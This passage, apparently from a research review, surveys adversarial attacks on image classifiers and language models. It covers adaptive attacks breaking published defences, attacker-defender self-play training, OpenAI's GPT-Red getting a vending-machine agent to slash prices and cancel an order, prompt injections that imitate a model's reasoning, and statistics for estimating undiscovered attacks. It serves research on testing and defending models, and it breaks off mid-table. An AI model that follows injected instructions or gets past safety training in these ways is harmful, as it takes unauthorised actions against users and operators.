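Many researchers tried to protect classifiers by other means. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which leave adversarial examples in place but give PGD no useful slope to follow. This can happen in several ways, each with its own remedy:

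- Some defences clean up the picture with an operation that has no usable gradient. The new attack ran this step normally but computed the gradient as if the step changed nothing. The approximation works because the cleaned picture closely resembles the original.
- Some make random changes to the picture, so the gradient from one run is misleading. The attack averaged the gradient over many runs.
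- Some pass the picture through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attack rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, with four falling to zero accuracy. The remaining two of the nine defences used adversarial training. The attacks didn't invalidate the claims of Mądry and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 classifier kept 47 per cent accuracy.

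Researchers who first tested the seven defences wrongly took a failed search for adversarial examples as evidence that the classifier was safe. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of this mistake. If random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, the search is faulty. The search is also faulty if it doesn't always succeed when allowed to change the image without limit, since it could then replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Engineers can run these checks on any frozen classifier, however it was trained.

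Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one and found that most added no robustness.

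The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original tests. Many researchers had tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting the attack, which is like testing a new Go program only against an attacker trained to beat its predecessor. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the classifier, so the attack could fail even if it found the maximum.

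Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every published defence fails. But they reported on every defence they selected, and the wider record is similar. Carlini writes in *yet another broken defense* that he has broken more than 30 published defences.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with a new component were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component stops the training attack from finding real adversarial examples, the classifier is trained only against weak attacks and remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

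### Standard tests and the leading scores

Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, to make results comparable. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the suite's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks, and combination of different kinds of attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack or any stronger known attack.

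RobustBench puts Mądry and colleagues' classifier at 44.04 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with the 46 per cent they originally reported. Years of better attacks have lowered that figure by only about two points, which supports their conjecture about PGD. The leaderboard also lists four published defences with accuracies between 0 and 1.35 per cent, hardly better than a classifier with no defence.

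The best score on the leaderboard has risen from 59.53 per cent, for a method published in 2019, to 65.87 per cent in 2020, 71.07 per cent in 2023 and 73.71 per cent in 2024. The 2024 classifier is a large network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as first.

At least one newer result is higher. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. In a smaller experiment, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 57 per cent when a network trained only on real CIFAR-10 pictures to 74 per cent when generated pictures made up nine-tenths of the data. Wu and colleagues tested the last checkpoint of each run, whereas earlier work had picked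 the checkpoint that did best under attack on 1,024 held-out pictures. Their high score suggests that the last checkpoint of a long adversarial training run can be a good one, although they don't report how much robustness varied between checkpoints.

AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of a defence that adds an unusual component to an adversarially trained classifier. The table shows four such cases from RobustBench. MeanSparse filters a trained network's internal signals, and the neural ODE block is a layer that processes its input in many small steps.

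| Dataset and added component | Accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row, the improvement measured with AutoAttack disappears under a better attack. The attack on MeanSparse uses Athalye and colleagues' 2018 method of replacing an awkward operation with a simpler one when computing the gradient. For the neural ODE block, the testers made adversarial examples against the original classifier and used them on the altered one.

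Even the most thorough attack search gives only an upper limit on a classifier's true robustness. A certificate gives a lower limit. One classifier on RobustBench has been proved to classify every allowed version of 32.24 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the best attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64 per cent. Its true robustness is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.73 per cent.

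Adversarial training also makes classifiers somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8, the robust classifiers averaged 87.5 per cent on unaltered pictures, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points. The gap has narrowed in recent years, but the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers still average nearly 6 points below the best ordinary one. Balcan and colleagues' game has an extreme version of this loss of accuracy, since the robust classifier does not use 2,000 features that are almost perfect when nobody is attacking.

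### AI agents that write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. Language models have begun to change this. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave AI agents the code of 75 defences, 51 in their original research versions and 24 in simplified versions from a course on testing defences, and asked them to produce adversarial examples. An ensemble of agents broke 87 per cent of the course versions and 37 per cent of the research versions. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the results, broke 30 per cent of the research versions.

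In an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps, which shows where agents failed. They counted a defence as broken if the attack at least halved its accuracy. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code at the time.

| Step | Defences completed (of 51) |
|---|---|
| Run the classifier on a picture | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
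| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a repeated attack work | 11 |

The model failed on 20 defences before it got the classifier to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Defences therefore often survived an agent's attack because their code was awkward to work with. Agents have become much better at programming since 2025, so these success rates probably understate what they can do now.

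The benchmark's designers included only a few versions of adversarial training, because an attack that works on one is likely to work on the others. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well adversarial training holds up. The designers also warn that breaking their copy of a defence doesn't prove that the best version of it fails. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which makes it practical to attack every new defence before release.

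### Attacks outside the training set

All the leaderboard scores above assume that the attacker changes each colour value only slightly. Real attackers may instead rotate a picture, shift its colours or add fog. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on the standard attack set gives limited protection even against changes that are small by other measures.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, prove a bound on how much worse a classifier can do when the attack set grows. Call the training attack set S and the larger set T. The classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then chooses a class from them. The variation over T is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures. The bound is

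> worst-case loss over T ≤ worst-case loss over S + ρσ × (variation over T)

Here σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output.

The proof starts with the unaltered picture, which both attack sets contain. The worst-case loss over S is therefore at least the loss on that picture. Moving from the unaltered picture to the worst one in T shifts the features by no more than that picture's largest feature distance, which raises the loss by at most ρσ times that distance. Averaging over pictures gives the bound. If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and the variation is 0.1, the larger attack set adds at most 0.2 to the loss.

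This holds for any classifier of this form, whether or not its training converged. But to calculate the variation over T, engineers must know what T contains. Dai and colleagues avoid this requirement when a known function limits the variation over T in terms of the variation over S, for every feature extractor the network could learn. Reducing the variation over S then lowers the bound, even if engineers never see an attack from the rest of T. Such a function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the unaltered picture, for example, the variation over S is always zero, but the features may still change greatly over T.

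The bound also suggests a training method. Dai and colleagues penalised variation over the training attacks and found that this could improve resistance to unforeseen attacks on several datasets. It raised accuracy by 21 per cent over the previous best method against attacks limited by a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. The improvements on some new attacks are evidence of transfer, but they don't establish the function that the guarantee requires.

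Broader tests give much worse results. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite their earlier benchmark of methods meant to resist multiple or unforeseen kinds of attack. The best method was 3.30 per cent accurate under the worst-case attack from a wide range. This figure depends on the benchmark's choice of attacks and their strength, so it isn't directly comparable with the 73.71 per cent on RobustBench. But it shows that a high score on one set of attacks can be a poor guide to the worst case over many.

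Dai and colleagues conclude that no single frozen classifier is likely to resist every present and future kind of attack. They propose judging defences partly by how quickly engineers can update them. When a new attack appears, the classifier should keep some accuracy against it from the start and recover the rest within a set time, without losing its resistance to older attacks or its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Under this standard, as with Montasser and colleagues' defender that keeps learning, some new attacks will succeed before the defender can adapt.

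## How do language models trained against attackers fare against new attacks?

Attackers can send a language model any text, whereas those who alter a photograph must keep each colour value within a known limit. Researchers also have no search method for text as dependable as PGD is for images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that gradient methods are unreliable for language models because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Several groups have therefore trained language models against attackers that are also language models. These defenders resist many attacks that were missing from their training, but they do much worse against attacks designed for them.

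The attacks fall into two groups, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to make the model follow instructions it should ignore. The attacker either enters them in the chat to try to override the developer's rules (a direct injection) or places them in something the model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page (an indirect injection).

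### The theorem behind Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers it, and a reward model scores the answer between −1 and 1. In the idealised game, every unsafe answer scores −1 and every safe answer scores 0 or more. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model. The proof is by contradiction:

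1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is also −1.
3. A defender that refused every request would score at least 0. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

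Step 2 treats the answer to a prompt as fixed, but language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a helpful, safe answer scores 1. The attacker always sends a prompt on which the defender can do no better than refuse, so the defender scores 0. On some other prompt, the defender gives an unsafe answer half the time and a helpful, safe one otherwise, which also averages 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender loses nothing by answering it this way because the attacker never sends it. This is an equilibrium, even though half the answers to the second prompt are unsafe.

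*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by treating the game as sequential. It requires the defender to respond as well as possible to each prompt separately, including prompts the attacker never sends, which is called a subgame perfect equilibrium. If the defender can always refuse and refusal never scores below 0, a best response can't include any answer that scores below 0, so every answer the defender might give is safe.

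The stronger conclusion depends on a much stronger assumption, that the defender already responds perfectly even to attacks nobody has sent. The attacker plays no part in the proof. During training, the defender earns rewards only on the prompts it receives, so good answers to other prompts have to come from generalisation, which the theorem doesn't address.

### From the ideal game to a trained model

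Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. When they stopped training after 200 steps, the defender was avoiding harmful answers nearly 100 per cent of the time against the attacker it was training with. But their largest model still gave harmful answers to 37 per cent of hostile prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, down from 74 per cent before training. Under the theorem, this figure would be zero at equilibrium, so the model was still far from equilibrium.

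Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool automatic judges, such as the reward model the theorem relies on. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with one judge and testing with another, and most of the safety scores still improved. The gains therefore don't come only from one judge's errors, but this check can't detect errors that both judges share.

The assumption that refusal never scores below 0 depends on the relative sizes of two penalties. In the actual reward, a harmless response earns h and a harmful one loses h. The defender also earns r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r for doing the opposite. Refusing a harmless request therefore scores h − r, which is negative if r is larger than h. A harmful answer to a request that the judge considers harmless scores r − h, which should be negative but is negative only when h is larger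 than r. The theorem therefore fits this reward only if the designers penalise harm more heavily than needless refusal.

Liu and colleagues also reward both players for using the right format, and the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request. With these rewards the game is no longer zero-sum, so they reinterpret the rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one of the limits they list forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, and step 3 of the proof needs a defender that refuses everything. A defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers harmless ones could replace it, but nobody has shown that a defender can tell the two apart however well the attacker disguises them.

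Finally, the theorem covers every prompt because its ideal attacker can send anything, but the real attacker rewrote requests from a set of 26,000, one message at a time.

### Results against unfamiliar attacks

Training both sides together produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used the same tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks. When they trained the attacker and defender together, no tactic appeared in more than 30 per cent of the attacks. The defenders also improved. The largest model gave harmful answers to about 50 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts after training on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37 per cent after self-play.

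MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender because Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull a shared model's weights in conflicting directions. They first teach the attacker 20 rewriting strategies from examples, then freeze each model in turn while the other learns.

Wen and colleagues tested generalisation by attacking three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model with automated methods that neither loop had used. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The last row comes from a separate test, in which a request counts as successful if any of ten multi-message strategies worked.

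| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (request sent unchanged) | 25.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 |
| X-Teaming (several messages) | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

Both loops helped against every unfamiliar attack tested, but least against the strongest ones. MAGIC cut the success rate of GCG by about three-quarters and that of X-Teaming by only a tenth. It showed a much larger improvement on WildGuardTest, a standard benchmark with a fixed set of hostile prompts, where harmful answers fell from 36.5 to 2.3 per cent, as scored by the same judge used in training.

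Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers struggled to find better attacks, and the paper concludes that the game gradually reached an equilibrium. But AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate of 55 per cent shows that much better attacks still existed, so it is more likely that the attacker had got stuck.

Another experiment by Wen and colleagues complicates the case for training both sides, because training the attacker as well mainly reduced refusals of harmless requests. When the attacker stayed frozen throughout, the defender gave harmful answers to 12.7 per cent of WildJailbreak's hostile prompts, compared with 19.8 per cent for full MAGIC. But it answered only 81 per cent of the harmless requests in another benchmark, compared with 94.5 per cent for full MAGIC.

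### GPT-Red

OpenAI ran a far larger loop to train GPT-Red, the attacker it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used about as much computing power as the whole reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round went as follows:

1. The system chose a task, such as answering a question from a set of files, and one defender from a varied population.
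2. It chose a place where an outsider could plausibly add text and gave GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking private data.
3. GPT-Red tried drafts on the defender, studied the responses, and submitted a final attack.
4. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. Rejected attacks earned nothing.
5. The defender resumed its task from the point where it met the attack.
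6. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earned one for resisting and finishing its task.
7. Both models learned from the result.

The population of defenders mattered for the same reason as in AlphaStar's league. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's weakness. In a run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one of them often failed against others. A model tested with attacks developed against a different model can therefore look safer than it is.

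OpenAI studied the dynamics in smaller runs, where the attacker tried to make the defender break a developer's instruction. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. These runs were making progress, although cycling could produce the same dips. When OpenAI tested attackers against defenders from other stages of training, later attackers did better against almost every defender. The defender's scores on held-out tests also rose almost steadily.

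GPT-Red's attacks worked on a system outside its training. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on the simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, its released model. GPT-5.6 was therefore not one of the defenders in this loop. Even if the loop had converged, an equilibrium theorem would have covered only those defenders, so evidence that GPT-5.6 resists attacks has to come from tests.

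### How new were the attacks on GPT-5.6?

OpenAI held back several kinds of material from training. For one test, it ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded over repeated trials against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For another, it withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all software tasks in which an agent edits files and runs commands.

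| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half, withheld datasets and withheld area | GPT-Red | Harder attacks or unfamiliar tasks | Resisted more than 50% in every set, and up to 89% |
| Live red-teaming exercise | GPT-Red, adapting to each model | The scenarios | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | The individual attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
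| Attacks from a 2025 competition | People | Attacks written by people | Resisted all of them |

The first row shows that the training generalised from easy attacks to hard ones and from familiar tasks to new ones. But between 11 and almost 50 per cent of the attacks in these sets still counted as successes. OpenAI notes that errors in labels and scoring keep any model from reaching 100 per cent on some tests, so the true failure rates may be lower.

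The live exercise was a much harder test than replaying old attacks because GPT-Red could question GPT-5.6 and revise its attack. The under-4-per-cent figure excludes the effect of any safeguards outside the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect injections of 3.77, 3.32 and 2.94 per cent on the three versions of GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time on the version called Sol.

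These are averages over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts, though attempts on the same task probably aren't independent.

GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it attacked GPT-5.6 using what it had learned from attacking older models. A stricter test would retrain GPT-Red against the frozen GPT-5.6, similar to the last round of the Go experiment.

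The competition attacks were written by people rather than GPT-Red, which makes them the most independent test in the table. But they were also the least adaptive, because they predate GPT-5.6. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on human-written direct injections from TensorTrust, an online game, and it did better than GPT-5.1.

The jump from 5.2 to 95.9 per cent shows that training can protect a model against a known class of attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class, in which planted text resembles the defender's private reasoning, and OpenAI had trained several models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors by the time it released GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1's score is better evidence about unknown attacks. That model had already had substantial robustness training, yet it failed against about 95 per cent of attacks from a class its developers hadn't seen. OpenAI highlighted this class because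 it worked so well, so most new classes of attack would presumably be less effective.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, who had earlier broken many of the defences for image classifiers, reported attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the most promising of four approaches: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests changes, and human attackers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

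Three of the defences had trained a model on examples of attacks. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 per cent of the time, and the evolutionary search raised this to 96 per cent. Attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded every time on a benchmark of harmful requests, and attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case the team tried.

Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on a fixed or weak set of attacks. They say meaningful robustness has come only from training that searches for new attacks inside the loop, and only against the kinds of attack it searches. By that standard, the loops behind Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and GPT-Red are a better approach than the three defences that failed. Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, which cites the earlier study as a reason to train a stronger attacker.

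Even training against a changing attacker does not guarantee robustness to new attacks. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports a 100 per cent success rate against R2D2, which had been trained against GCG. The attack was a different method, which searches at random for a useful ending to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, although that detector was trained with a min-max objective to catch adaptive injections.

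Human attackers can still succeed where automated search fails. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. OpenAI found the reverse on the 2025 competition scenarios, where GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent against GPT-5.1 and people in 13 per cent. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first counts a scenario as broken if anyone in a large crowd succeeded, whereas OpenAI compares average success rates. OpenAI adds that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't tried.

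Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already used adaptive attacks to bypass eight other defences, every one they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### What Google found with Gemini

Google DeepMind's experience shows that the same model can perform very differently on the two kinds of test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5. They generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with correct responses, and trained the new model on the pairs, and they also used reinforcement learning.

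They first replayed 1,799 prompts against Gemini 2.5, containing attacks that they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The tools in these prompts were not in Gemini 2.5's training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. They then ran the attack methods again, this time against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best attack from each method got the model to leak a passport number.

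| Tool under attack | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Training almost eliminated the beam-search attacks, which rely on strings of random-looking text. It did much less against the other two methods, which write ordinary language. On the calendar tool, TAP worked almost as well as before. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The 18 and 94.6 per cent figures don't come from identical tasks, because the replay covered more tools and kinds of data, but the difference between them is still large.

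Even the adaptive tests used the same three methods that produced the training attacks. Shi and colleagues say that training may give some protection against other methods, but that nobody can measure protection against unknown attacks. The same limitation applies to GPT-5.6, but its result of under 4 per cent against an adapting attacker is far better than Gemini 2.5's.

However, a newly adapted attack is not always the strongest. Shi and colleagues tested three attack methods against eight added defences for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed on the undefended model did better than attacks developed on the defended one. They suspect that these defences only blocked the search for attacks, as obfuscated gradients do in image classifiers. A thorough test therefore needs both kinds of attack.

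Adding a warning to the prompt reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.5's calendar tool from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one unauthorised action, and may fail against longer attacks. They recommend several layers of protection because training alone won't make a model immune.

### Outside tests of the 2026 models

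Most outside evidence on the newest models concerns jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training than on prompt injections. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Even so, according to the security vendor Penligent, the same card reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch.

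In September 2026 OpenAI described a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on tests by its own staff and outsiders. OpenAI checked that the new model resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds, then attacked it with its latest automated attackers. The second check is more informative, although OpenAI built both the attackers and the model.

Independent researchers have begun to build adaptive tests. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents 21 scenarios in which an attacking language model sees the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach. Attacks succeed 0 to 1 per cent of the time if only the attacker's first message is counted. A test that ended there would make almost any of these defenders look safe, but it would leave out what the attacker could learn from being refused.

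## What do the attacks found so far say about those not yet found?

No test covers every attack, so engineers have to infer how a defender would do against the untested ones. Standard statistics work for this if attacks come at random from a fixed source. They become unreliable when the attacker learns from the defence, and engineers are then left mostly with estimates of how much effort the next successful attack will take.

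### Attacks drawn at random

Suppose testers draw 300 attacks independently from a fixed source, such as a program that writes hostile prompts, and a frozen defender resists them all. If the source's true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, if all n attacks fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

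The bound holds however the engineers trained the defender, but only if the draws are independent and the defender doesn't change. If the 200th attack succeeds and the engineers retrain on it, rerunning the same 300 attacks without a success doesn't establish the bound, so they need 300 new ones. Lower bounds take more trials, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million without a successful attack.

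If some attacks succeed, engineers also want to know whether they have seen most of the kinds that work. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed an estimate for such problems while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers. Suppose testers sort 1,000 successful attacks by kind, and 40 are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is that 40/1,000, or 4 per cent, of further successes will be of new kinds.

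This is because an attack picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4 per cent chance of being one of the 40, the only ones whose kind does not appear among the other 999. The next attack from the same source has almost the same chance of being of a kind not yet seen.

This estimate also needs independent draws from a fixed source, but it assumes nothing about how many kinds exist or how common each one is. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes it as a test of whether software is ready for release. The upper bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true figure averaged 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was too low in 47 per cent of the samples. A cautious tester would add a margin. *Optimal discovery with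 probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a limit on the error that holds for any mix of kinds.

The estimate also depends on how testers group the attacks. It is 100 per cent if they count every differently worded prompt as a separate kind, but zero after a thousand ring wins against KataGo if they count all ring attacks as one kind.

A related formula, published by Good and Toulmin in 1956, predicts how many new kinds a longer search will find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with a butterfly collector who had trapped 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. To predict how many new species the same amount of trapping would add, the formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ...) and gives 75. The formula becomes unreliable when the future search is much longer than the past one.

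Some flaws stay hidden until engineers repair others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound covers a defect hidden behind another, because no user can reach it yet. But this applies only to the current version of the software, and an attacker-defender loop keeps changing the defender. For example, if all the first KataGo attacker's wins used the early-passing trick, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that its next win would be of a new kind would have been zero. Yet the ring attack appeared once researchers had blocked that trick.

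### An attacker that learns

Both calculations fail against an adaptive attacker because it changes its source of attacks after seeing the defence. It can look for a rare attack that the random tests missed and then use it every time. The Good-Turing estimate fails because a kind of attack that was very rare in the test can make up all the later successes.

Testers can keep the zero-failure bound valid by counting each attack campaign as one trial. If 300 independent campaigns all fail, each free to adapt within the same budget, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such campaigns would succeed. This can take a lot of compute. The ninth attacker in the Go experiment took 1,005 GPU-days to train from the eighth, so 300 campaigns of that size would take more than 800 years on one GPU. The bound would also cover only attackers trained in the same way from the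 same starting point.

### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers face the same difficulty in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. If a fuzzing campaign has found no bug, the residual risk is the chance that the next input will reveal one.

Testers who have found no bugs have none to sort into kinds. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) instead applies the Good-Turing estimate to the paths that inputs take through the program's code. If any input that reveals a new bug also takes a new path, the chance of reaching a new path is an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance of revealing a new bug. In one example, the chance of reaching a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing and 0.8 in a million after a day.

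The estimate suits a blackbox fuzzer, which keeps making random changes to the same starting inputs. Greybox fuzzers, the most popular kind, save any input that reaches new code and make further changes to it, so they get better at reaching the code beyond it. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) called the resulting error adaptive bias and found that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to be that low.

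Researchers have found partial remedies. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, reports an adjusted estimator that almost never fell below the true chance of reaching new code. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, predict how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code later in a campaign. They shuffle the results within many short stretches of the campaign. The fuzzer changes little during each stretch, so the shuffled results behave roughly like draws from a fixed source. They fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic scales and extend it. On four of five programs, their error was at most a tenth of a standard method's, and the predictions reached up to three times the length of the campaign so far.

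The standard estimate can also be far too high, because one input may reach many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the first input reaches 23 pieces, so the estimate is 23, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input had reached. On real programs, this cut the median error to a fifth.

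Even an accurate estimate applies only to the fuzzer that produced the data. Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the assurance to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's.

These remedies are hard to transfer to language models. A program has a finite list of code branches, and testers can record which ones each input uses, but no comparable list for a neural network would cover every new jailbreak. Testers would have to invent their own categories, and a new attack might not fit any of them.

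### Forecasting rare failures in deployment

Even without an adaptive attacker, a model may receive far more prompts in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the model's worst failures from each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt causes a failure. For example, a model that usually refuses a request may still answer it once in 10,000 tries.

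As the number of prompts grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros in the odds.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
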